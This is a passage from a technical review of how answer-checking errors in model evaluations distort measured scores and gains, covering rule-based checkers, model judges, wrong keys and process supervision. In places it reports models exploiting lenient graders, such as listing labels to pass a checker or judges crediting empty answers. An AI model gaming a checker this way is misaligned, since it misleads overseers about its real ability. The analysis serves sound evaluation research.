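The percentages are again shares of all 500 items, not error rates. At least 81 of the answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones, probably many more. Cai and colleagues give the model's score on these problems as 52%, or 260 answers. If 260 answers were right, the rule-based checker rejected 20% of the right answers, and the judge accepted 70% of wrong answers against 69% of right ones. If the 260 are only the answers that the rule-based checker credited, then 312 were right, and the judge accepted 89% of wrong answers against 74% of right ones. On either reading, the judge's approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

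The 52 rejections also need a caveat. According to the paper's description of the experiments, the rule-based checker tests numerical equality, but the answer in the island example failed an exact string match. A checker that compared numbers should have accepted that answer.

### Two checkers, two scores

All three audits rely on people or language models to judge which answers are right. Xin avoided this by rewriting answer keys with rules that preserve their value, so the rewritten keys are right by construction. Xin applied 43 such rules to 4,990 keys from GSM8K, MATH, Big-Math and a synthetic set, and counted a rejection as an error only if the checker is advertised as handling that kind of rewriting.

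| Checker | Rewritten keys | Accepted | Accepted, real keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Reference checker (string, number, algebra) | 31,266 | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Xin concludes that acceptance ranges from 53.8% to 95.2% "on identical inputs", but the second column shows that the inputs differ, because each checker is tested only on the rewritings it is supposed to handle. Leaving out the synthetic keys narrows the gap from 41 points to 31 and swaps the top two checkers, although the paper describes the order as preserved. The bottom two keep their places, and the results still support the main finding that a researcher's choice of checker can decide whether many right answers count as correct.

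Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten keys, though the comparison includes rewritings that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle. Still, a researcher who reports only that Math-Verify graded the answers leaves out a choice that can matter more than the choice of library.

Xin attributes most failures to trivial typing differences, with whitespace and punctuation causing 93% of the errors in Math-Verify's default setting. However, about half of the rewritten keys tested in that setting were whitespace and punctuation changes, so the 93% reflects the mix of tests. The checker rejected 37.2% of those changes and nearly the same share, 37.5%, of the rewritings in set notation. The ranking of causes would change if real answers contained more sets and fewer stray full stops. Xu and colleagues, who started from real outputs, ranked language first among the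 causes.

For the same reason, the acceptance rates are not estimates of how often a checker fails on a model's answers. Xin acknowledges that models don't produce the rewritings in equal proportions, but still calls the measurement a lower bound on the false negative rate for real outputs. That doesn't follow, because a model that never types a full stop inside its answer will never trigger the most common error, so its false negative rate could be lower than the one measured.

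He and colleagues compared checkers on real outputs, but their results are less precise and don't include error rates. They discarded the Qwen2.5 and PRIME checkers after a manual inspection and ran the rest on a reasoning model's solutions to problems from NuminaMath-1.5, a large public collection. For each checker, they counted how many problems had no correct attempts, one, two, and so on. From these counts and human judgments, they found that an older MATH checker and the one from the DeepScaleR project made more errors in both directions than Math-Verify. Two versions of Math-Verify differed only trivially, so for that library the settings seem to matter more than the version.

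### Why rules reject and judges accept

A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if one of its rules establishes that the answer equals the key, so it rejects correct answers in forms its programmers did not foresee. Wrong answers rarely pass, because a flaw in the program would have to make the checker treat them as equal to the key. The flaws described above are rules that delete something meaningful, such as an exponent or a unit, and tolerances that are too wide for the size of the answer.

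A language model acting as judge can recognise that "three hours" and "180 minutes" are equal without a rule for it, but it can also accept an answer without first establishing that it equals the key. Cai and colleagues give an example of such a false positive. The problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ⋯ + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model being graded copied the series with the wrong signs and then repeatedly wrote an empty box. The rule-based checker found nothing to match and rejected the response, while the judge accepted it.

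Judges also respond to features unrelated to the answer. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which researchers gave judges a single symbol, or a stock opening for a line of reasoning, in place of a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

How the experimenter uses the judge probably matters as much as which model it is. Cai and colleagues used TinyV, the small verifier that Xu and colleagues trained, and their paper describes its input as the problem and the model's solution, without mentioning the key. A judge without the key has to decide whether the mathematics is right, rather than only whether two expressions agree. GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' audit only had to compare expressions, and so did the two models in Xu and colleagues' audit, whose joint approval was right in 199 of the 200 responses that people reviewed.

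Huang and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which a judge reviews only the answers that the rules have rejected. Recall rose by about 3 points, and precision stayed above 98%. The judge can add few errors as long as the rules have already credited most right answers and few wrong ones remain for it to accept. Using the hybrid to train a model is riskier, since the model can learn which incorrect responses the judge accepts.

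Some checkers don't err in the usual direction. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, though the wrong answers in that test were artificial. Cai and colleagues' judge accepted 168 wrong answers and also rejected more right answers than the rules did. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Their example is a logic benchmark whose checker tests only whether the predicted labels are correct. Models trained on it learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule that produces them, and the checker accepted their answers even though it is deterministic.

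### When the key is wrong

All the audits above treat the key as correct. If the key to a problem is wrong, even a perfect checker will reject every right answer to that problem. It will accept a wrong answer only if the model makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, or saw the key during training. Wrong keys therefore mostly cause false negatives, which no improvement to the checker can remove.

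Many large collections come from websites and textbooks, and copying or translating the problems introduces errors. He and colleagues built their training set mainly from NuminaMath-1.5, which has 896,000 problems with written solutions. They extracted the answer from each solution again and kept the problem only if that answer matched the stored key. This catches copying errors but not wrong solutions, and it also drops correct keys that the program cannot read. Although dropping those keys should make the remaining problems easier to check, Huang and colleagues measured the lowest recall, 78%, on this collection. Evidently, a program that can read the key cannot always read other ways of writing the same answer.

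The problems themselves were often faulty. He and colleagues asked people to inspect a few hundred of those that had passed the earlier filters and found several like these:

- "Which number is greater than 0.7", with no numbers to choose from
- "Which of the following numbers is equal to 33 million?", with nothing following
- A question about the number of triangles in a figure that is missing

All of the incomplete questions had passed a filter that required the model to match the key in at least one of 16 attempts. He and colleagues suggest that the model matched the key because it had trained on similar problems or because the answers were easy to guess. These are the worst items in the set for an experimenter who wants to know whether the model's reasoning is sound, because no valid argument leads from an incomplete question to its answer, so every match is a false positive.

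The researchers then had two language models vote on every problem, 16 times each, and removed between 1,000 and 2,000 of roughly 105,000. A problem needed only 9 favourable votes out of 32 to stay in, so the true number of faulty problems could be considerably higher.

Xu and colleagues' two models found three wrong keys in Big-Math while judging responses. The models had not been asked to look for wrong keys, so the total could be much higher. A study that Gupta and Joshi review gives a better idea of how often grading goes wrong. Its researchers used a model's supposedly wrong answers as wrong labels in an experiment on noise, but 16.4% of those answers were right and had been rejected because the key was incomplete or the equality test failed. Human marking of individual solution steps also produces wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K,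 a collection of such marks, are wrong.

A key can also be just one of several defensible answers. "How many natural numbers are less than 10?" has the answer 9 or 10, depending on whether zero counts as natural. *Theoria* (2026) suggests that careful checking reduces such cases but doesn't eliminate them. The paper describes a system for verifying reasoning written in ordinary language. Its developers tested it on the cleanest part of HLE-Verified, a version of the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam whose problems and keys other researchers had already validated. The system certified 105 answers as correct, and 9 of them (nearly 9%) did not match the key, including 5 of the 73 in mathematics. The paper classifies all nine as defensible answers that differed in convention, interpretation or the way the answer was extracted. The developers had an interest in that reading and describe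 their own adjudication as favourable, so some of the nine may not be due to ambiguity.

Answer keys for very hard problems are hard to verify because few people can solve the problems independently. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, that addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. Some of those errors may be in a problem's wording, so the share of wrong keys could be smaller. At the original launch in July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier was about 5%. At that level, wrong keys lower a model's score only slightly, because it would have failed most of those problems anyway. As models improve, wrong keys account for a growing share of their apparent failures, and eventually for most of them.

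## How do label errors change the size of a measured gain?

Wrong answer keys and overly strict checkers lower a score, and correct answers reached by luck raise it. An oversight experiment usually compares two scores, so errors that affect both partly cancel in the difference. The remaining error depends on whether the checker errs equally often on both methods' solutions.

### Equal errors shrink a gain

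Suppose a baseline method produces 100 solutions, 60 of which meet the target. The checker credits 54 of those 60 (90%) and 2 of the other 40 (5%), so the baseline scores 56%. A better method produces 100 solutions, 70 of which meet the target. At the same rates, the checker credits 63 of those 70 and, on average, 1.5 of the other 30, so the better method scores 64.5%. The true gain is 10 points, and the measured gain is 8.5.

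In general, let *q* be the share of solutions that meet the target, *s* the true positive rate (the share of those solutions that the checker credits) and *f* the false positive rate. The score *m* is then

*m* = *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*q*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies this formula to language models that act as judges, calls it the "classical misclassification relationship". If *s* and *f* are the same for both methods, the first *f* drops out of the difference:

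*m*₂ − *m*₁ = (*s* − *f*)(*q*₂ − *q*₁)

The factor *s* − *f* is the Youden index, *J*, which is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 in the example. Replacing a solution that misses the target with one that meets it raises the chance of credit from 5% to 90%, so each replacement adds only 0.85 of a point to the score on average.

Epidemiologists have long used this result to compare disease rates. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) gives the example of a survey in New York and Chicago that misdiagnoses some people. The paper assumes that diagnostic errors are equally common in both cities and that nobody ends up in the wrong city's sample. Experimenters who test models know which method produced each solution, so the second assumption holds. The first is more of a concern, because final-answer matching may mislabel one method's solutions more often than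 another's.

Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, re-analysed a clinical trial that used a questionnaire to decide whether each patient had responded to the drug sildenafil. The questionnaire correctly classified 97% of true responders and 88% of true non-responders, so *J* was 0.85, the same as in the example. It classified 48% of the treated patients and 14% of the placebo group as responders, a difference of 34 points. Dividing by *J* gives a true difference of about 40 points (the paper's figure is 41, from rounded percentages).

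When the errors are equal, the measured difference is never larger than the true one, apart from sampling chance. It also has the right sign if *J* is positive, and Gullen and colleagues point out that *J* must be positive when both error rates are below 50%. This kind of error therefore doesn't undermine a statistically significant gain. A nonsignificant gain is harder to interpret, because the method may have failed or label errors may have hidden its success. If *J* is zero, the label can't detect any gain. *J* may have been close to zero for the model judge that Cai and colleagues tested.

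The score itself can be too high or too low. With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, the score is exactly right for a model that meets the target on a third of the problems, too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) makes the same point about medicine, where the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

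Some papers report a relative gain instead of a difference. If the checker rejects some good solutions but never credits bad ones, both scores shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays correct. Crediting bad solutions lowers the ratio. Cappelleri and Chambers show this with an invented trial in which 80% of one group and 40% of the other respond. The measured ratio stays at 2 however many responders the test misses, but falls to 1.88 if the test wrongly counts 5% of the non-responders. The reverse holds for a relative drop in failures, which is distorted when the checker rejects good solutions. A rise in the score from 60% to 70% cuts failures by a quarter, but a checker that misses 10% of good solutions would show failures falling from 46% to 37%, only a fifth.

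### How many more problems an experiment needs

A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. Random variation in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so if label errors reduce a measured difference to *J* times its true size, detecting it takes roughly 1/*J*² times as many problems. That is 1.4 times as many at *J* = 0.85, twice as many at 0.7, and four times as many at 0.5.

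An experimenter with perfect labels would need about 350 problems per method to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level for the rise from 60% to 70%. With the checker's labels, the experimenter would need about 520. This is slightly more than multiplying by 1/*J*² would give, because the measured scores lie closer to 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

*Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* reports the same effect for a trial with 2,512 patients, where a program would read medical notes to decide whether a certain conversation had taken place. With perfect classification, the trial could detect a difference as small as 5.4 points. If the program is right 80% of the time, both when the conversation took place and when it did not, *J* is 0.6 and the smallest detectable difference rises to 5.4/0.6 = 9 points. The paper's own calculation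 also gives a figure just under 10 points.

These figures apply when each method is tested on different problems. Researchers usually run both methods on the same problems, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but label errors can remove much of that advantage. Suppose the better method solves everything the baseline solves, plus another 10% of the problems. With perfect labels, about 70 problems would be enough to detect the gain. If the checker's errors fall at random on individual solutions, the experimenter needs about 230, because the errors create apparent differences on problems where the two methods did equally well. If the errors instead depend on the problem, as when an awkward answer key makes the checker reject every right answer, most of them cancel and about 85 problems are enough. The clustering of rejections described earlier suggests that real checkers lie between these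 cases.

### Unequal errors can create, hide or reverse a gain

Testing on more problems does not correct a measured gain if the checker is more lenient towards one method than the other. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines a systematic error as one that would remain even in an infinitely large study. It calls errors that are equally likely in both groups non-differential and all others differential. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues warn in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology* that even a slight shift in error rates as the true rate changes may have a dramatic effect on a study's power.

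If method 1 has rates *s*₁ and *f*₁ and method 2 has rates *s*₂ and *f*₂, the measured gain has three parts:

*m*₂ − *m*₁ = (*s*₁ − *f*₁)(*q*₂ − *q*₁) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁)*q*₂ + (*f*₂ − *f*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

The first term is the real gain, shrunk as before. The *s*₂ − *s*₁ term is the change in how often the checker accepts good solutions, weighted by the share of solutions that are good. The *f*₂ − *f*₁ term is the change in how often it accepts bad solutions, weighted by the share that are bad. The table gives four worked examples.

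| Case | Meet the target | True positive rate | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 60% → 70% | 90% → 90% | 5% → 5% | 56% → 64.5% |
| False gain | 60% → 60% | 90% → 90% | 5% → 15% | 56% → 60% |
| Hidden gain | 60% → 68% | 100% → 100% | 25% → 6% | 70% → 70% |
| Reversed ranking | 60% → 65% | 100% → 100% | 25% → 6% | 70% → 67% |

In the false gain, the new method is no better, but more of its bad solutions end in the right answer, so the score rises by 4 points. This could happen if training on matched answers taught a model to guess well. In the hidden gain, sound solutions rise from 60 to 68 out of 100 problems, while bad solutions with the right answer fall from 10 to 2, so the total stays at 70. In the last row, bad solutions with the right answer also fall from 10 to 2, but sound ones rise only to 65, so the better method scores 3 points lower.

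The general condition for a reversed ranking follows from the formula. Method 2 is better but scores lower when

(*s*₁ − *s*₂)*q*₂ + (*f*₁ − *f*₂)(1 − *q*₂) > (*s*₁ − *f*₁)(*q*₂ − *q*₁)

Measured accuracy can fall even when a model produces more sound solutions. If the checker never rejects a sound solution, this happens when the number of lucky solutions, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, falls by more than the number of sound ones rises. A similar reversal is possible when the target is answer correctness, so that lucky solutions count as correct. Suppose the checker credits no wrong answers, but the better model gives more complicated answers, so the checker credits 90% of its right answers and 95% of the weaker model's. If the better model is right 63% of the time and the weaker model 60%, their measured accuracies are 56.7% and 57%.

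Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, found that false positive rates, and particularly the difference between them, caused most of the bias in medical screening. The formula suggests this is because most people who attend a screening are healthy, so 1 − *q* is close to one and a change in *f* changes the result by almost the same amount. The same holds for mathematics problems that a model can rarely solve. On easy problems, *s* has more weight, so it matters more if the checker rejects correct answers written in unusual forms.

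Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case of a reversed ranking, although the labels came from language-model judges rather than an answer-matching program. Two judges marked the responses of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points ahead, but the two judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right responses from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For one judge, *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's responses and 0.38 on Qwen's.

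In mathematics, Gemma was ahead by only 0.3 points, yet the judges put it behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points. The two models' values of *J* were fairly close, and the data could not rule out that they were equal. But equal *J* does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a checker credits 5 more of every 100 good solutions from one method and 5 more of every 100 bad ones, *J* is unchanged but that method's score rises by 5 points. An experimenter therefore has to compare *s* and *f* separately.

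The published flawed share can't show whether *f* is equal, because it falls as solvers improve even if the checker is just as lenient. Walter and Irwig (1988) make the same point about medical tests and how common a disease is in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*.

If instead both methods have the same flawed share, their false positive rates differ, and the measured gain is usually too large. For example, if 10% of each method's credited solutions are flawed and the checker rejects no sound ones, the true gain is only nine-tenths of the measured gain. Whether label errors shrink or inflate a gain therefore depends on whether the false positive rate or the flawed share stays constant when a method improves.

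### The highest score a judge can reach

In debate and similar experiments the score is usually the share of questions on which a judge picks the option that the key marks as correct. With two options and a share *e* of wrong labels, a judge whose true accuracy is *a* agrees with the label in two ways. Either both are right, or both are wrong, since only one wrong option exists. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the label's, the measured accuracy is

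*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, a perfect judge scores 1 − *e*, and a judge who flips a coin still scores 50%. With 8% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 92%. If a judge's true accuracy improves from 70% to 85%, its measured accuracy rises from 66.8% to 79.4%, a gain of 12.6 points instead of 15.

A judge can score above 1 − *e* only if it tends to repeat the label's mistakes. If 8% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score 92%, while a judge that gave the key's answer on every question would score 100% despite being right only 92% of the time. This could happen if the judge model had seen the benchmark in training. If a protocol made such a judge think harder about the mislabelled questions, its verdicts would improve but its score would fall.

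The formula assumes that one of the options is right. If both the key and the other option are wrong, a careful judge has no reason to prefer either and would match the key about half the time. If 8% of questions were like this, the judge's ceiling would be about 96% instead of 92%. An experimenter who knows only that 8% of the keys are wrong cannot tell which ceiling applies.

### Performance gap recovered

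Weak-to-strong studies often report the "performance gap recovered". They compare three models: a weak supervisor, a strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the same strong model trained on correct labels (the ceiling). The measure is the second model's improvement over the supervisor divided by the ceiling model's improvement over the supervisor. If their true accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, the second model has recovered half of the gap.

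Label errors in the test leave this ratio unchanged if they occur at the same rates for all three scores, because both differences shrink by the same factor *J*. With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, the three scores become 56%, 64.5% and 73%, and 8.5/17 is still one half. Such errors therefore distort a weak-to-strong result less than an ordinary gain. But chance variation does not shrink with the two differences, so the estimate becomes less precise.

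Error rates that differ between models do change the ratio. If the false positive rate rises to 15% only for the model trained on weak labels, its score rises to 67.5% and the recovered share to 68%. If it rises to 15% only for the ceiling model, that model scores 75% and the recovered share drops to 45%. False positives are a particular concern for the ceiling model because it often trains on the same kind of answer-key labels that the experimenter later uses to test it. Any habit that earns undeserved credit in training will probably also earn it in the test, and weak supervision will then look less successful than it was.

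The cancellation applies only to errors in the final scoring. Wrong labels in the ceiling model's training data can make the model itself worse, which lowers the denominator of the ratio and makes weak supervision look better than it is.

### Lucky answers accumulate under pass@N

Pass@N counts a problem as solved if the checker credits at least one of N samples. On a problem that the model never solves soundly, each sample still has a chance *f* of getting credit. If samples are independent, the chance that pass@N counts the problem as solved is 1 − (1 − *f*)^N.

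| Samples per problem | Credited if *f* = 0.1% | Credited if *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47% |
| 256 | 23% | 92% |

A false-positive rate of 1% per sample would hardly matter in an ordinary score, but with 256 samples per problem it credits about 92% of the unsolved problems. A checker that looks strict on single answers can therefore greatly inflate pass@N. Repeated sampling removes most false negatives, however. If the checker rejects 10% of sound solutions at random, it rejects three independent ones in a row only once in a thousand times. Sampling more does not help when the answer key is wrong or unreadable, because every sound solution then fails.

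The 92% figure is the worst case for an average rate of 1%. Lucky answers are probably much more common on some problems than on others, since a small whole number is easier to guess than a long expression. If half of the unsolved problems have a rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of zero, pass@256 credits about 50% of the unsolved problems. If a tenth have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, it credits only about 10%.

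The worst case cannot have applied to Minerva's results on MATH. On about 15.5% of the 5,000 test problems, or 775, none of Minerva's 256 samples matched the reference answer. If every unsolved problem had a lucky rate of 1%, only 7.6% of them would have no match, so 775 problems without a match would imply more than 10,000 unsolved problems in a set of 5,000. The lucky rate on many of Minerva's failures must therefore have been well below 1%.

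### Why a reward model changes the error rates

Best-of-N uses a reward model to choose one of N samples, and this choice can change the false positive rate even though the checker stays the same. Suppose 30% of a model's samples on a problem are sound, 5% are lucky and 65% end in a wrong answer. The flawed share of the samples the checker credits is 5/35, or 14%, and the checker credits 5 of every 70 unsound samples, or 7%.

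Reward model A recognises right answers but cannot tell sound solutions from lucky ones. It makes any solution with the right answer ten times as likely to be chosen as one with a wrong answer. Reward model B also favours sound solutions by a factor of ten, but favours lucky ones only by a factor of two. The selected solutions are then as follows:

| | No selection | Reward model A | Reward model B |
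|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 72% | 80% |
| Lucky | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong answer | 65% | 16% | 17% |
| Score by matched answers | 35% | 84% | 83% |
| Flawed share | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 43% | 13% |

Reward model A scores slightly higher, but B selects a sound solution more often, by almost 8 points. A's selection doesn't change the flawed share on this problem. It removes most of the wrong answers but keeps the unsound solutions that happen to reach the right answer, so the remaining unsound solutions are much more likely to get credit. The assumption of equal errors fails here because the label's error rate depends on how each reward model chooses solutions, which is what the experiment compares.

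Even a reward model like A can raise the share of credited solutions that are flawed across a whole benchmark. If half of the problems are easy (90% of samples sound, none lucky) and the other half are too hard (5% lucky, none sound), single samples would score 47.5%, and about 5% of the credited solutions would be flawed. A reward model that always found a right answer among many samples would score 100%, but half of its credited solutions would be flawed. Selection adds the most credit on problems where right answers are rare, which are also the problems where right answers are most often lucky. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues found that more samples did not close the gap between matched answers and human reading.

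### Wrong keys matter most near the ceiling

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, that the checker is otherwise perfect, and that no model happens to give a wrong key's answer. The score is then 95% of the true accuracy. The table shows how quickly the wrong keys come to dominate the apparent failures:

| True accuracy | Score | Apparent failures | Share of failures due to wrong keys |
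|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 5.9% | 83% |

If a new method halves the true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.9% to just under 6%, a reduction of 14%. The formula for equal errors understates this problem because the gain in points hardly shrinks (0.95 instead of 1). At a true accuracy of 98%, no method can gain more than 2 points, but wrong keys can still move the score by up to 5.

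Wrong answer keys cancel out in a comparison only if they affect both models' scores equally. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. Model P answers 99% of all problems correctly, including those with wrong keys, and scores 94.1%. Model R has seen the benchmark in training and reproduces 40% of the wrong keys. It answers 98% of the other problems correctly. Its true accuracy is about 96%, but it scores 95.1%, which puts it above P. In a 30-problem set such as the yearly AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single wrong key can change the gap between two models as much as a problem that only one of them solves.

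## Did label errors hide the benefit of supervising steps?

Step labels cost far more than an answer key because someone has to read the solutions. Two early experiments on whether they are worth the money seem to disagree. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that outcome supervision and process supervision led to about the same accuracy on GSM8K. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that process supervision was clearly better on MATH. Both groups measured accuracy by matching final answers. Their models are now several generations old, but later work on supervising steps still builds on these two results.

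### Two ways to train a solver

Uesato and colleagues started every solver from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained the process-supervised solver to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The outcome-supervised solver saw only five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those whose final answer matched the key, and repeated this for up to five rounds. Its label for each problem was therefore a single number rather than a full written solution.

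In the test, each solver generated 96 solutions to every problem. Under majority voting, the researchers took a random solution from those with the most common final answer. In a second setting, a reward model trained on matched answers weighted the votes, and the researchers took the solution it scored highest among those with the winning answer.

They also measured the flawed share by having two annotators read 200 solutions with the right final answer from each of ten systems and mark the first major mistake, if any. GSM8K answers are integers, so the checker should credit almost every sound solution. The share of problems solved soundly is therefore close to the credited share times one minus the flawed share. The last column below gives this product.

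| Solver and selection method | Matched answers | Flawed share | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised, majority vote | 76.5% | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Process-supervised, majority vote | 77.7% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| Outcome-supervised, outcome reward model | 83.4% | 12.4% | 73.1% |
| Process-supervised, outcome reward model | 85.2% | 4.4% | 81.5% |
| Process-supervised, process reward model | 85.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |

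When solutions are graded by final-answer matching, the process-supervised solver leads by 1.2 points under majority voting and by 1.8 points when both solvers use the outcome reward model. When they are graded by whether the solution is sound, it leads by 7.5 and 8.4 points respectively, so answer matching hid about four fifths of the benefit.

The real results show the hidden gain described in the previous section. Under majority voting, the checker marks 39% of the outcome-supervised solver's unsound solutions as correct. If it did the same for 39% of the process-supervised solver's unsound solutions, that solver's 7.5-point lead would shrink to 4.6 points. But it marks only 28% of them as correct, which removes another 3.4 points from the lead.

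### How large the hidden gain is

The annotators often disagreed about which solutions were flawed. Their verdicts matched on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so chance would have produced about 80% agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.34). On the training solutions, where the task was to find the first wrong step, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, while a mistake in one with the right answer can be subtle.

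They therefore also report the flawed share under a lenient rule, which counts a solution as flawed only if both annotators marked a mistake, and under a strict rule, which needs only one. The process-supervised solver's lead in sound solutions under majority voting is 3.5 points with the lenient rule and 11.5 with the strict one, and with the outcome reward model it is 3.0 and 13.7 points. All four figures exceed its lead in matched answers. With samples of 200 solutions, the margin of error is roughly 5 or 6 points either way, so the 3.5 and 3.0 could be due to chance. It is fairly safe to conclude that the process-supervised solver reasoned better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

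The researchers printed five randomly chosen flawed solutions, which show why the two rules differ so much. In one, a baker sells 65 crates of bread against a target of 120. The solver wrote that 65 crates remained to be sold, when the number was 55. It then treated 65 as the number sold, subtracted it from 120 and got the right answer, 55. In another, the annotator objected only to a blank line before the final answer, and the researchers say they would have accepted the solution.

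The solvers also differed in more than the kind of feedback they received. The process-supervised solver had far more text to learn from, all of it written by people, so some of its advantage may come from imitating clear prose. The researchers chose the best of the outcome-supervised solver's five training rounds by its error on the test set, which makes its final-answer accuracy look slightly better than it is and may have narrowed the measured gap.

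Another of their solvers weakens the case for step labels. It started from the same five examples but trained on the solutions that an outcome reward model ranked highest, instead of on every solution with a matched answer. Apart from the five examples, its only supervision came from the answer key. Its flawed share was 5.5%, and it solved 81.5% of the problems soundly, the same percentage as the process-supervised solver with the same kind of reward model. Uesato and colleagues therefore conclude that a low flawed share requires either step feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

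### How a reward model trained on answers came to check steps

An outcome reward model can imitate step feedback because what it learns differs from its labels. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after each step, whether the solution's final answer would match the answer key. On 162 validation solutions with human step labels, its predictions agreed with the human labels on 85% of steps and with the answer-matching labels on only 77%.

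Timing accounts for part of this. If a solver makes its first mistake in step five and gets the wrong answer, the matched-answer label for step one is "incorrect", though no one could know that from reading step one. On the last step, however, the two labels differ only for solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and the reward model's predictions still matched the human labels more often there. It must have classified most of these solutions as incorrect, although such solutions were labeled correct in its training data.

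The researchers suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics.

A later theoretical paper, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), states the conditions for a similar effect in models that write out their reasoning before judging a solution. If the model cannot judge the solution at a glance, its verdicts are mostly right, and the validity of the steps almost determines whether the answer is right, then the written reasoning must contain information about the steps. The argument fails when the steps only loosely determine success. In mathematics, that would mean a high false positive rate, with many flawed solutions reaching the right answer.

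Label errors hid a real difference between the solvers, but the outcome and process reward models performed almost equally well on GSM8K by either measure. Selecting solutions with the process reward model instead of the outcome reward model raised the process-supervised solver's rate of matched answers by 0.7 points and its rate of sound solutions by 1.4. The process reward model had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions to learn from, and it was not independent of the outcome reward model because the researchers initialised it from that model.

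### Step supervision on MATH

Lightman and colleagues supervised only the reward model. They used the same solver throughout, a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training. They scored each reward model by Best-of-N, where the reward model picks one of the solver's N solutions to each problem and the pick counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer.

The researchers trained the outcome reward model on 100 random solutions per problem, labeling each solution by whether its final answer matched the reference answer. For the process reward model, they hired people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to and including the first negative one. The annotators had the correct final answer but no reference solution. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

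Final-answer matching influenced even this human-labelled dataset. To get more information from each label, the researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but whose answer did not match the key. This should over-select sound solutions that the checker rejected by mistake, since those also earn high ratings. The annotators could correct these mistakes because they read the steps. The selection also left out most solutions whose answers matched, and only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer. PRM800K therefore contains few flawed solutions with the right answer, which are the ones where step labels can add the most information.

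On 500 held-out MATH problems, the process reward model picked a solution with a matching answer 78.2% of the time when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions grew. The researchers then repeated the test on 234 questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions each. The process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

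Nobody read the selected solutions to check whether they were sound, but the size of the process reward model's lead gives some protection against this source of error. On the examination questions, 12.5% of its credited choices would have to be flawed to erase the lead, even if all of the outcome reward model's were sound. If 10% of the outcome reward model's credited choices were flawed, that figure would rise to 21%. A model trained to reject bad steps is unlikely to choose more flawed solutions than one trained on matched answers. The test also favoured the outcome reward model, because its training labels used the same criterion as the score. The process reward model would very probably still lead if solutions were scored for soundness, and its true lead may be larger than the measured one.

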